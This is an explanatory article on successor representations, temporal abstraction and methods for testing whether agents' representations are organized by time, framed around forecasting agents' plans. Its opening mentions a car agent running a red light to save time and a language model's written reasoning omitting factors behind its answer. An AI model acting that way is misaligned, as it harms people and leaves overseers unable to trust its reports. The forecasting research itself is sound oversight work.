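# Temporal structure in learned representations and the prediction of agents' plans

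## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A learned representation is the internal description of situations that an animal or an artificial agent builds from experience. Two situations can have similar representations because they look alike or because they are close in space. A representation has temporal structure when two situations are represented similarly if one tends to come soon after the other. An influential theory in neuroscience holds that the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, represents situations this way.

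The theory raises two questions about artificial agents, including language models. The first is whether their learned representations also place situations that occur close together in time near each other. The second is whether an observer who knew this structure could forecast an agent's plans many steps ahead. Even if the representations have this structure, it might not be enough for forecasting, because a representation can accurately capture which situations usually follow which without containing the plan the agent is currently following.

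A reliable forecast would give people time to act. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that is about to run a red light to save time, where a warning would let someone intervene. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) write that the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers is an unreliable substitute for a forecast, because it often omits factors that shaped the answer.

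### A maze in the language of reinforcement learning

Most research on both questions uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. A small maze is enough to introduce them. Each letter or dot below is a square, the dashes are a wall, and the agent moves one square at a time. The only way from the upper corridor to the lower one is through the gap beneath J.

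```
A   .   .   B   J   .   .   .   .   D
--------------
C   .   .   .   .
```

Each square is a state, a situation the agent can be in. In chess, a state would be an arrangement of pieces on the board. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Wandering aimlessly is one policy, and walking straight to C is another. A reward is a number the agent receives, such as 1 for reaching food in C and 0 everywhere else.

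A reward that comes soon usually counts for more than the same reward later. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the rate: a reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ times its full amount. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there under its policy:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

R(s) is the reward in state s, and E is the average over all the outcomes that chance or a random policy could produce. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent walks straight to C, and the episode ends there. C is nine steps from A and six from B, so the value of A is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the value of B is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. With γ at 0.5, these values fall to about 0.002 and 0.016, so food that far away hardly matters. Values also depend on the policy. An aimless agent takes longer to reach C, so every square outside C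 has a lower value for it.

For a maze this small, a program can keep one value per square in a table. Larger problems need a neural network, which passes each input through layers of simple units that each compute a number, called an activation. The network produces one list of activations, often hundreds of numbers long, when the agent is in A and another when it is in B. Two states have similar representations when their lists are close, for instance when the lists, treated as points in space, are a small distance apart.

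In a straight line, A is closer to C, which is one square away through the wall, than to B, which is three squares away. But walking from A takes three steps to B and nine to C, so a representation with temporal structure would put A closer to B. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) make this point with a similar walled grid in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*.

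How close two states are in time also depends on how the agent moves, even in the same layout. *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation* (2022) illustrates this with two 64-cell rooms joined by a single open cell. Giving the agent a ready-made routine for following walls makes the distances between states much smaller. Anyone looking for temporal structure in a network therefore needs to know both the layout and how the agent behaved while it was learning.

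### Grouping states and grouping actions

Temporal abstraction means describing things over many time steps at once, and the term covers two ideas. Applied to states, it means treating situations that occur together as a unit, so that the squares from A to B become "the upper corridor". Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, sketches how memory might do this. Each event leaves a trace that fades over several steps. If a trace lasts three steps, the trace of an event at time 1 is still faintly active when another event occurs at time 3, and the overlap links the two events. After enough repetitions, the earlier event partly activates the later one before it happens. Events with overlapping traces gradually form clusters, and slower fading produces larger clusters.

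Temporal abstraction, when applied to actions, means choosing a whole course of behavior in one decision. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave this idea its standard form, the option. An option has a set of states where it is available, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a stopping condition, which may be probabilistic. In the paper's example, the option of opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. In the maze, "go to J" could be available anywhere in the upper corridor, with a policy of moving right and a rule to stop on arrival. A single step counts as an option that lasts one time step, so an agent can use the same methods to choose among long and short actions.

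Sutton and colleagues kept options independent of any particular way of grouping states, so an agent can have options without a temporally structured representation, or have such a representation and still choose only among single steps. In practice, researchers often derive options from groups of states. Machado and colleagues argue that a representation based on which states follow which is a natural source of options. In the maze, for example, if the squares of the upper corridor form a cluster, its exit at J is a convenient place for an option to end.

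Options matter for forecasting because people can follow behavior more easily at that level. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for finding options, contrasts the forces at a robot's joints with steps such as reaching the stairs and going down to the first floor. An observer would usually prefer a forecast of such steps. But the options that suit an environment are only possibilities, and the observer also needs to know which one the agent is carrying out.

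### From Tolman's rats to the successor representation

Textbook histories usually trace the idea that animals carry a map of their surroundings to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In experiments that Tolman reviewed in 1948, rats learned the layout of a maze while exploring it without reward, which the dominant theories of the time could not easily explain. Tolman called what they had learned a cognitive map. According to *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps*, however, the explicit meaning "map-like representation" comes from a separate revival of the term in the 1970s.

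By then neuroscientists had a candidate for the map's physical basis. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. The discoveries of place cells and of grid cells in a neighboring region won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

The link to time came from computer science. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) dealt with programs that estimate future reward and must generalize from familiar states to less familiar ones. Dayan argued that how much a program should generalize from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are. With food in C, the value of C is 1 and the value of A is only 0.39, so a program that treated the two squares as nearly the same because they touch would badly overestimate A. Dayan's solution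 was the successor representation, a table of how many discounted future visits to each state an agent can expect from each starting state under its policy.

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) applied this idea from computer science to the brain, proposing that the hippocampus computes a successor representation. On this account, a place cell signals how soon and how often the animal can expect to be at the cell's preferred location, not just where the animal is now. The two interpretations make nearly the same predictions in an open room, where nearby places are also the ones the animal is likely to reach soon, but they differ where there are walls or habitual routes. The theory also applies beyond physical space. In the paper's example, the hippocampus of a person leaving work would represent that moment by what is likely to follow: the commute,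 collecting the children from school and, later, being at home.

*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* notes that the proposal also offers an explanation of Tolman's rats. A successor representation keeps separate records of reward and of which states follow which. A rat that has explored the maze without reward already has the record of states, so it can work out the new values as soon as food appears. Neuroscientists continue to build on the theory. For example, *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* applies it to the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus.

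### Plans and forecasts

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "planning" broadly. Klissarov and colleagues apply it to any use of a model of the environment to produce or improve decisions, including practice on simulated experience. An agent could plan in this sense throughout its training and end up with a better policy but no plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say an agent is planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

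From here on, "plan" means an internal representation of future actions or their effects that influences what the agent does next. This definition still requires influence but no longer requires evaluation, because an observer can exploit a plan however the agent arrived at it. Suppose someone can tell from a network's activations in A that the agent will end up in D, but altering those activations never changes the route. The activations carry information about the future, but they are not a plan because they don't influence what the agent does.

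A forecast is an observer's prediction, made in advance, of an agent's later states or actions. Levy and colleagues adopt the word for a similar reason, to keep statements about a model's future behavior apart from the ordinary operation of a network, which people also call prediction. Chung and colleagues distinguish two forms. An action forecast gives probabilities for the next L actions, given the current state and action:

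P(Aₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₂, …, Aₜ₊ₗ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

An event forecast gives the probability that something specific will happen within L steps. For an agent in A, "right four times, then down" is an action forecast, and "it will reach D within twelve steps" is an event forecast. The event forecast is less specific about the path. D is nine steps away, so the forecast would still be correct if the agent doubled back once, which adds two steps. Even an observer who knows the policy cannot get either forecast directly from it, because later actions depend on future states.

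### Why a map of time is not yet a plan

Suppose the agent goes to C on half of its trips and to D on the other half, and that each trip ends on arrival. Both squares are five steps from J, so the successor representation of J has the same entry for each of them on every trip, ½ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.30. An observer who recovered this map perfectly from the agent's activations would give C and D equal odds, even on trips where the agent had chosen D before it left A.

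The missing fact can be as simple as which option is running. If the agent chose "go to D" back in A, its move at J depends on that choice as well as on J. Sutton and colleagues describe this dependence for options in general. A map with finer states could separate the two trips by treating "in J on the way to C" and "in J on the way to D" as two states. But to use that map, the observer must first find out which of the two states the agent is in, which amounts to inferring the plan.

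The map also leaves out detail by design. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with a full model of the environment, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. A successor representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, so an agent can use it quickly but can't rely on it for accurate answers to other questions.

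Chung and colleagues measured how much knowing an agent's plan can improve predictions of its actions. They trained a predictor to forecast MuZero's next five moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. MuZero is a program that searches ahead with a learned model. The predictor got all five moves right 40% of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87% of the time when it was also given MuZero's most-explored line of play. Sokoban involves no chance, and the agents always took their top-rated move, so the plan mostly supplied the result of a calculation that the predictor could not do itself.

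The same experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. For agents without an explicit search, access to the activations improved action forecasts only moderately, and Chung and colleagues could not say why. The activations might have contained plans, or they might have described the current state in a way that was easier to learn from. Temporal structure could improve forecasts in the second way even if the activations contained no plan. Finding a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. MuZero searches again at every step and may favor a different line after the next move.

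## Computing a successor representation and what it predicts

Anyone looking for a successor representation in a brain or a network needs to know what numbers to expect. For a small environment, the whole table takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compute, and even there its values differ from those in a map of physical distances.

### From single steps to long-run visits

The table, written M, has one row and one column for each state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy:

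M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + …], where s₀ = s.

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t, and 0 otherwise. The sum starts at the current step, so every state has at least one visit to itself. Carvalho and colleagues start the sum at the next state, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those below.

The layout and the policy together determine the transition matrix P, whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that the agent's next state is s′ if it is now in s. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, because the multiplication adds up the chances of every route through an intermediate state. In the same way, Pᵗ gives the probabilities for t steps. The average of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so

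M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because at step 0 the agent is certainly where it started. This is a geometric series. Multiplying it by γP moves each term one place along and loses only the first, so γPM = M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

If R lists the reward in each state, the expected reward t steps ahead is PᵗR, and adding up the discounted terms gives the state values, V = MR. For a single state s, V(s) is the sum of M(s, s′)R(s′) over all states s′, where M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ the agent can expect when starting from s.

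### A one-way corridor

Take a new environment, a corridor of four squares called A, B, C and D. The agent starts in A, moves one square to the right at every step, and ends its trip in D. With γ at 0.9, M is:

| Starting state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row describes the future from one state. An agent in A will reach D in three steps, so the last entry in A's row is 0.9³, or 0.729. If D holds food worth 1, the value of A is also 0.729. If someone moves the food to C, the value of A becomes 0.81, and the agent can work this out without learning anything new about the corridor.

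A column shows which states lead to a given state. The column for C is 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0. The values rise as the agent approaches C and drop to zero once it has passed C, because it never returns.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman matched the rows and columns to the activity of hippocampal neurons in an earlier paper, *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. If each neuron stands for one state, the activity of all the neurons at one moment is a row, and the activity of one neuron across all locations is a column. The neuron for C would therefore fire in A and B as well as in C, but not in D. Its field would stretch backward, against the direction of travel, as experimenters have recorded on linear tracks. A neuron that signaled only the current location would not be expected to respond differently in B and D.

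### Learning the table from experience

An agent does not need to know P to learn M. After each step from s to s′, it can adjust every entry in the row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)].

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, scales the adjustment. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which compares the old estimate, M(s, j), with a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate counts a visit now if s is j, plus the discounted visits to j that the agent expects from the state it has just reached. The update is the standard rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards.

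Suppose every entry in the corridor's table starts at zero and η is 0.5. On the first trip, only the diagonal entries grow, each to 0.5. On the second, the step from A to B uses the 0.5 now stored in M(B, B), and M(A, B) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. M(A, C) stays at zero until the third trip and M(A, D) until the fourth. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, found that entries for more distant states also converged later in a simulated network of neurons learning a four-section track. A table learned from only a few trips therefore gives distant states too little weight, as if γ were smaller.

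*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes two other ways to obtain M. An agent can learn P and compute M from it just before each decision, or it can apply the temporal-difference rule to remembered steps while resting. All of these methods can produce the same table in a stable environment, but they respond differently when the environment changes.

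### Two kinds of closeness

"Close in time" can mean two things in a successor representation. One state may soon follow another, which makes the entry linking them large, or two states may lead to similar futures, which makes their rows similar.

Adding a second entrance, E, that also opens onto B shows the difference. The agent starts some trips in A and others in E, and never goes from one to the other, so M(A, E) and M(E, A) are both zero. But the rows for A and E have the same entries for B, C and D, and the Euclidean distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. The rows for A and D are farther apart, at about 1.59, even though every trip from A reaches D and M(A, D) is 0.729.

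The entries of M also depend on the order of the two states. M(A, D) is 0.729, for example, but M(D, A) is 0. The distance between the rows for A and D is the same in either order, so a researcher who compares activations by distance is testing whether rows are similar, and cannot tell from that distance alone which state comes first.

Stachenfeld and colleagues used the distance between two places' rows to represent how far apart the places seem. They simulated an enclosure divided by a partly passable boundary, and the distance between the rows for points on opposite sides grew as the boundary became harder to cross. People similarly overestimate the distance between two places when a state or national border runs between them. The simulation is a possible explanation for this bias, but it is not direct evidence that people compute such rows.

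### How the discount factor sets the horizon

Janner (2021), in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, interprets γ as the probability that the future continues after each step, so it ends with probability 1 − γ. An entry in M is then the expected number of visits before the end, with no discounting. On average, this future covers 1/(1 − γ) states, counting the current one. That is 2 states when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

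The horizon is gradual. With γ at 0.9, about 35% of the total weight in a row falls on visits ten or more steps ahead if the agent never stops. The horizon in seconds also depends on how long each step lasts. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* samples rodents' paths 10 to 12 times a second, and at that rate a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about one second, while 0.995 gives nearly 20 seconds.

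A walk that may end at any step also appears in web search. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that M is the core of a method for ranking pages by how often a random surfer would visit them. The surfer follows another link with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to a chosen starting page. The states in the calculation do not have to be places.

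Different values of γ emphasize structure at different scales. In a task set in an imaginary museum, *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* reports that moderately high values emphasize the museum's wings, while lower values emphasize its individual rooms. Over a short horizon, a visitor will mostly be in the current room and those next to it, but over a longer horizon, visitors who start in different rooms of the same wing have much the same future.

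Computing the representation at several values of γ also preserves information that a single value loses. With γ at 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean that a visit is certain in two steps or that it has a 90% chance of happening in one. With γ at 0.5, the first case gives 0.25 and the second 0.45. With enough values of γ, one could in principle recover the probability of a visit at every delay.

### Finding regions in a random walk

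M can reveal regions that no single entry makes obvious. Consider six states arranged as two triangles, with one link between them:

```
1         5
| \     / |
|  3 - 4  |
| /     \ |
2         6
```

The agent keeps moving forever, choosing among the available links with equal probability. From 1 it goes to 2 or 3 with probability 1/2 each, and from 3 it goes to 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each.

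With γ at 0.9, M(3, 4) is 1.77 and M(3, 1) is 1.64. Judged by these entries, 4 is closer to 3 than 1 is, even though 4 is across the bridge, mainly because 4 has more links and is visited more often. Comparing rows reverses the order. The row for 3 is 1.20 from the row for 1 and 2.21 from the row for 4, since an agent in 4 is expected to spend more of its near future in the other triangle.

The eigenvectors of P show this pattern. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state. If each state's number is replaced by the average over the states that could come next, every number is multiplied by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number, so it contains no information about regions.

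The next eigenvector can be found by symmetry. Give 1 and 2 the number 1, give 3 some number b, and give the other triangle the same numbers with a minus sign. If λ is the eigenvalue, the average from 1 requires λ = (1 + b)/2, and the average from 3 requires λb = (2 − b)/3. Combining them gives 6λ² − λ − 3 = 0, and the larger solution is

λ = (1 + √73)/12 ≈ 0.795.

This makes b about 0.59, so the numbers for states 1 to 6 are 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. The sign changes only at the bridge, which splits the states into the two triangles. The eigenvalue measures how slowly the effect of the agent's starting side fades. Measured by this pattern, the effect shrinks to 0.795 of its size at each step, so it halves about every three steps.

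M has the same eigenvectors as P, but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1/(1 − γλ), which gives more weight to slow patterns. With γ at 0.9, the pattern that separates the triangles has a weight of 3.52, about four times that of the next pattern. With γ at 0.5, its weight is 1.66, less than twice that of the next. As in the museum, a longer horizon makes large regions stand out.

### Bottlenecks and eigenoptions

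Mathematicians usually find such regions with the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links between states. If W records the links and D holds the number of links from each state on its diagonal, the normalized Laplacian is D^(−1/2)(D − W)D^(−1/2). For a random walk, its eigenvalues are 1 minus those of P, so 0.795 becomes 0.205. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact conversion between the Laplacian's eigenvectors and those of M. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in M correspond to those with the smallest eigenvalues in the Laplacian. The conversion rescales each state's number but keeps its sign, so the signs still separate the two triangles.

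The equivalence depends on a random walk over two-way links. The one-way corridor has no such links, and all four eigenvalues of its M are 1, so they cannot be used to rank patterns from slow to fast.

States 3 and 4 are bottleneck states, because the agent must pass through both to get from one triangle to the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues applied the same method to an enclosure with four rooms. The second eigenvector divided the enclosure into two halves, with its values changing steeply at the doorway. Splitting each half again separated all four rooms. The crossing points between regions are candidate subgoals.

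The eigenvectors can also be used to define options. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) take each eigenvector e and give the agent a reward of e(s′) − e(s) for a step from s to s′. An eigenoption is the policy that maximizes this reward and stops when no more is available. In the two triangles, an agent starting in state 5 would receive 0.41 for moving to 4, 1.18 for crossing to 3 and 0.41 for going on to 1, where the option ends. Reversing the eigenvector's signs gives a second option that leads the other way.

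This option passes through the bottleneck without stopping there. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling found that in a four-room environment, the first eigenoption to end at a doorway was the fifth. They also found that options leading only to doorways slowed random exploration, because the agent kept moving between rooms and rarely reached the corners. A few eigenoptions also slowed exploration, but a larger set sped it up considerably. The same map therefore suggests at least two kinds of subgoal, crossing points and far ends, so an observer could not assume that an agent's subgoals are doorways.

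### Large state spaces

A full table quickly becomes impractical. A thousand states need a million entries, and a video game has far more possible screens than an agent could ever list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with features, numbers that describe a situation. If φ(s) is the list of features for s, the successor features are

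ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

Suppose A and B in the one-way corridor are brightly lit, and C and D are carpeted. From A, the successor feature for light is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the one for carpet is 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. If a task gives a reward of 2 for each step on carpet and −1 for each step in the light, the value of A is 2 × 1.539 − 1.9, or about 1.18. A task with different rewards needs only new weights, as long as its rewards depend on the same features. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal whose preference for food or water changes with hunger and thirst.

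If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, successor features reduce to the original table. The learning rule is the same except that φ(s) replaces the count of visits, so a neural network can learn successor features from experience. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues trained such a network on the raw pixels of Atari games, where it also had to learn the features themselves.

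The choice of features affects what similarity means. If the features describe appearance, two states can have similar successor features because they lead to different places that look alike. So a researcher who finds that a network represents two states similarly has to check whether they lead to the same states or only to similar-looking ones.

### The same layout under another policy

Every number in M depends on the policy. Suppose the agent in the four-square corridor wanders at random, turns back at the ends and never stops. With γ still at 0.9, the column for C changes from 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 to about 2.67, 2.97, 3.93, 3.53. The entry for D rises from zero to the second largest because an agent in D now always returns to C on its next step. The backward skew has disappeared, although the corridor is unchanged.

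Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the same point in a larger grid. One square on the shortest path to the goal has an entry of 0.16 for an agent that wanders randomly and 0.66 for an agent with the best policy. Squares off the path have entries of zero under the best policy.

This dependence also limits how far an agent can reuse M when rewards change. Multiplying M by the new rewards gives correct values for the old policy. Those values may be enough to choose better actions, but doing so changes the agent's policy, so M must be updated. Learning new options has a similar effect. Machado and colleagues propose a cycle in which an agent uses its representation to find options, explores with them and updates the representation from the new experience.

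### Telling a successor representation from its rivals

Since an open room hardly separates closeness in space from closeness in time, finding that a network represents nearby places similarly there would not be much evidence for a successor representation. Three simpler explanations could fit: the network might encode straight-line distance, the length of the shortest path, or a one-step transition table, meaning P itself. They make different predictions in other conditions:

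| Test | Straight-line distance | Shortest path | One-step table | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a wall between two adjacent squares and let the agent explore again | No change | The two squares move apart | Only the rows for squares beside the wall change | Rows for squares farther away change too |
| Keep the layout but change the agent's habits | No change | No change | Entries for direct neighbors change | Entries for states many steps apart change too |
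| Compare pairs of states two and five steps apart | Depends on geometry | Two steps against five | Zero for both pairs | Depends on how soon and how often one follows the other |

The wall lets us distinguish straight-line distance from each of the other three, and comparing distant pairs lets us distinguish shortest paths from a one-step table. The table contains no information about either pair until the agent applies it repeatedly to look several steps ahead.

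Shortest paths and successor representations are harder to tell apart because walls change both. The best test is to change how often the agent uses each route while leaving every route open. The two triangles can also distinguish them without such a change. States 1 and 4 are both one step from state 3, so a map of shortest paths would place them equally far from it, but in the successor representation, the row for 4 is almost twice as far from the row for 3 as the row for 1 is.

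Measuring distant pairs can also distinguish a stored successor representation, M, from a stored one-step table, P, but behavior in a stable environment may not, because an agent that stores P can compute M when needed. Russek and colleagues therefore simulated two kinds of sudden change. In one, a reward appeared in a maze the agent already knew, as in Tolman's experiments, and the agent's stored M immediately gave it the shortest route from the start to the reward.

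In the other simulation, a barrier blocked the agent's usual route, and the agent experienced it only from the adjacent square. This updated the row for that square but not the rows for earlier ones, so when the agent was back at the start, it still headed for the barrier. In the one-way corridor, if the agent learned in C that D was out of reach, M(C, D) would fall, but M(A, D) would stay at 0.729 until the agent had made more trips. An agent planning with an updated one-step table would take a detour at once.

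If an agent adapts to the moved reward but fails to take the detour, that is thus evidence that it stores a successor representation. Taking the detour is harder to interpret, because the agent could also have recomputed M from an updated P, or corrected the earlier rows by replaying remembered steps before it set off.

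## Measuring whether a representation is organized by time

Most tests for a successor representation compare distances between states. To apply them to a real network, a researcher has to extract those distances from its activations and score how well they match a prediction, but factors other than time can also produce a good score.

### From activations to distances

The researcher chooses a set of states, such as the squares of a maze, and records one layer's activations whenever the agent is in one of them. Activations vary between visits, for example with the agent's previous move, so the researcher averages them over many visits to each state. If the representation is still changing, the average should include only recent visits. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) averaged over the last 50 words that a language model had read.

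The next step is to compute the distance between the averages for every pair of states. Eight states give 28 pairs. Euclidean distance and correlation distance are common choices. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two lists of activations, so it ignores their overall size. For example, the correlation distance between the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 is zero.

The theory being tested gives a second table for the same pairs, which lists either the number of steps between the states or the distance between their rows in M. Comparing two such tables is called representational similarity analysis, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out a standard procedure for it. As *Representational geometry* explains, the method does not require matching individual neurons in one system with units in another, so the same test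 works for a rat and a network.

In *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics*, Sariñana (2026) made this comparison for events from five people's life stories, described by features such as setting and theme. Distances between groups of events correlated positively with distances between their rows in M.

### A corridor that separates space from time

In a straight corridor, the distance between two squares equals the number of steps between them, so no comparison could tell a map of space from a map of time. Bending the corridor into a U solves this problem:

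```
1   2   3   4
----------
8   7   6   5
```

The agent starts every trip in 1, follows the numbers and stops in 8. Squares 1 and 8 touch across the wall, so they are one step apart in space but seven apart in time. Three other pairs are also directly above and below each other. With γ at 0.9, the distances are:

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Steps | Distance between rows of M |
|---|---|---|---|
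| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 2 and 7 | 1 | 5 | 1.93 |
| 1 and 8 | 1 | 7 | 2.08 |

If the network's representation is organized by space, all four pairs should be equally far apart in its activations, whereas if it is organized by time, the distances should grow down the table. Pairs in the same arm cannot distinguish the two, because positions 1 and 3, for example, are two apart by either measure. Across all 28 pairs, the correlation between straight-line distance and steps is only 0.22, so the network's activation distances are unlikely to match both well. The U still cannot distinguish a successor representation from a map of shortest paths.

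*An event map of memory space in the hippocampus* (Deuker, Bellmund and colleagues, 2016) used teleporters for the same purpose. People walked a fixed route past 16 objects in a virtual city, and three teleporters along the way moved them instantly to a distant district. Objects on either side of a teleporter were far apart in space but close in time. Across all pairs of objects, spatial and temporal distance had a correlation of −0.06. *Mapping sequence structure in the human lateral entorhinal cortex* (Bellmund, Deuker and Doeller, 2019) also compared elapsed time with the shortest walkable path.

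### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the correlation between the two tables. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls this distance correlation, a name that statisticians also use for a different quantity. Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, but distances between rows of M level off as the number of steps grows. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

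The 28 distances are not independent, because they come from only eight states. To find out whether a score could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the names of the states thousands of times, recompute the score each time and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

Dirichlet energy considers only states with a direct link between them:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

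Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for state i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if states i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that linked states have similar representations. But the energy is also zero if all states have the same representation, and halving every distance cuts it to a quarter without changing the arrangement. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs, linked or not.

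A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, can reproduce a chosen fact, such as a square's number along the route. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Four imaginary networks show how the measures differ in the U:

| What the activations contain | Correlation with steps | Normalized energy | Variation in square number that a probe explains |
|---|---|---|---|
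| A separate unit for each square | Undefined | 0.25 | 100% |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 0.22 | 0.073 | 76% |
| The square's row in M | 0.96 | 0.105 | 100% |
| The square's number | 1 | 0.021 | 100% |

Only the correlation clearly distinguishes organization by space from organization by time. The spatial map has lower energy than the successor representation because every linked pair in the U is also adjacent in space, and the energy gives no special weight to the pair 1 and 8. The probe does well on the spatial map because knowing the arm narrows the number to four possibilities. It also scores perfectly on the first network, which has no temporal structure.

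Researchers also often plot the activations along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages vary most. Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimize Dirichlet energy without collapsing, these components are the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. Low energy and a recognizable map are therefore not independent evidence. A plot of two components can also miss structure in the others. When Park and colleagues gave the days of the week a new order, the familiar order appeared in the first two components and the new order in the third and fourth.

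The measures can also disagree. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) saw a ring become clearer in such a plot as a language model read more text. A better fit should have lowered the normalized energy, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828.

A poor match does not rule out temporal structure either. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that features with large variation can dominate the distances and hide other features the network computes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that representations can serve a task equally well and still have different similarity tables.

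### Other reasons for a good match

**Visual similarity.** States that follow one another often look alike. If the upper arm of the U has blue walls and the lower arm has red ones, a network that encodes only color will place 1 far from 8. The best remedy is to assign appearances at random and change them for each network. Where that is impossible, a randomly initialized network with the same design shows how much of the match comes from the inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that similar inputs can make even random networks with different functions look alike. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which two random networks matched each other better than two networks trained on the same task.

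**Visit frequency.** An average over few visits is noisy, and noise makes states look farther apart. If σ² is the total variance of the activations between visits, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of independent visits to i and j, noise adds about σ²/nᵢ + σ²/nⱼ to the squared distance between them. An agent that wanders the U at random and turns back at the ends visits 1 and 8 half as often as the other squares. Noise therefore adds twice as much to the squared distance between 1 and 8, the pair that matters most, as to that between 4 and 5, which could look like temporal structure. Averaging the same number of visits for every state removes this bias. Frequency can also change the representation itself. Park and colleagues found that their grids were stretched in the middle, where the walk went most often, so a careful test would also balance visits during learning.

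A network trained to collect reward may represent states similarly because they have the same value. With food in square 8, value rises steadily along the route, so a network that encoded only value would pass the four-pair test. Value and time can be separated by placing food in both 4 and 5, starting trips from either end and stopping them at the food. Squares 1 and 8 then both have a value of 0.729, so a network that encoded only value would represent them identically. But neither square leads to the other, and their rows in M are 2.45 apart.

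A network with memory may still carry activations from the last state when it reaches the next. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* simulated this by giving each square of a four-by-four grid a random list of 4,096 numbers, then adding the average of its neighbors' lists. This step alone changed a plot of the first two principal components from a shapeless cloud into a clear grid. The result is a kind of temporal structure, but it reflects only the last step and contains no prediction of later ones.

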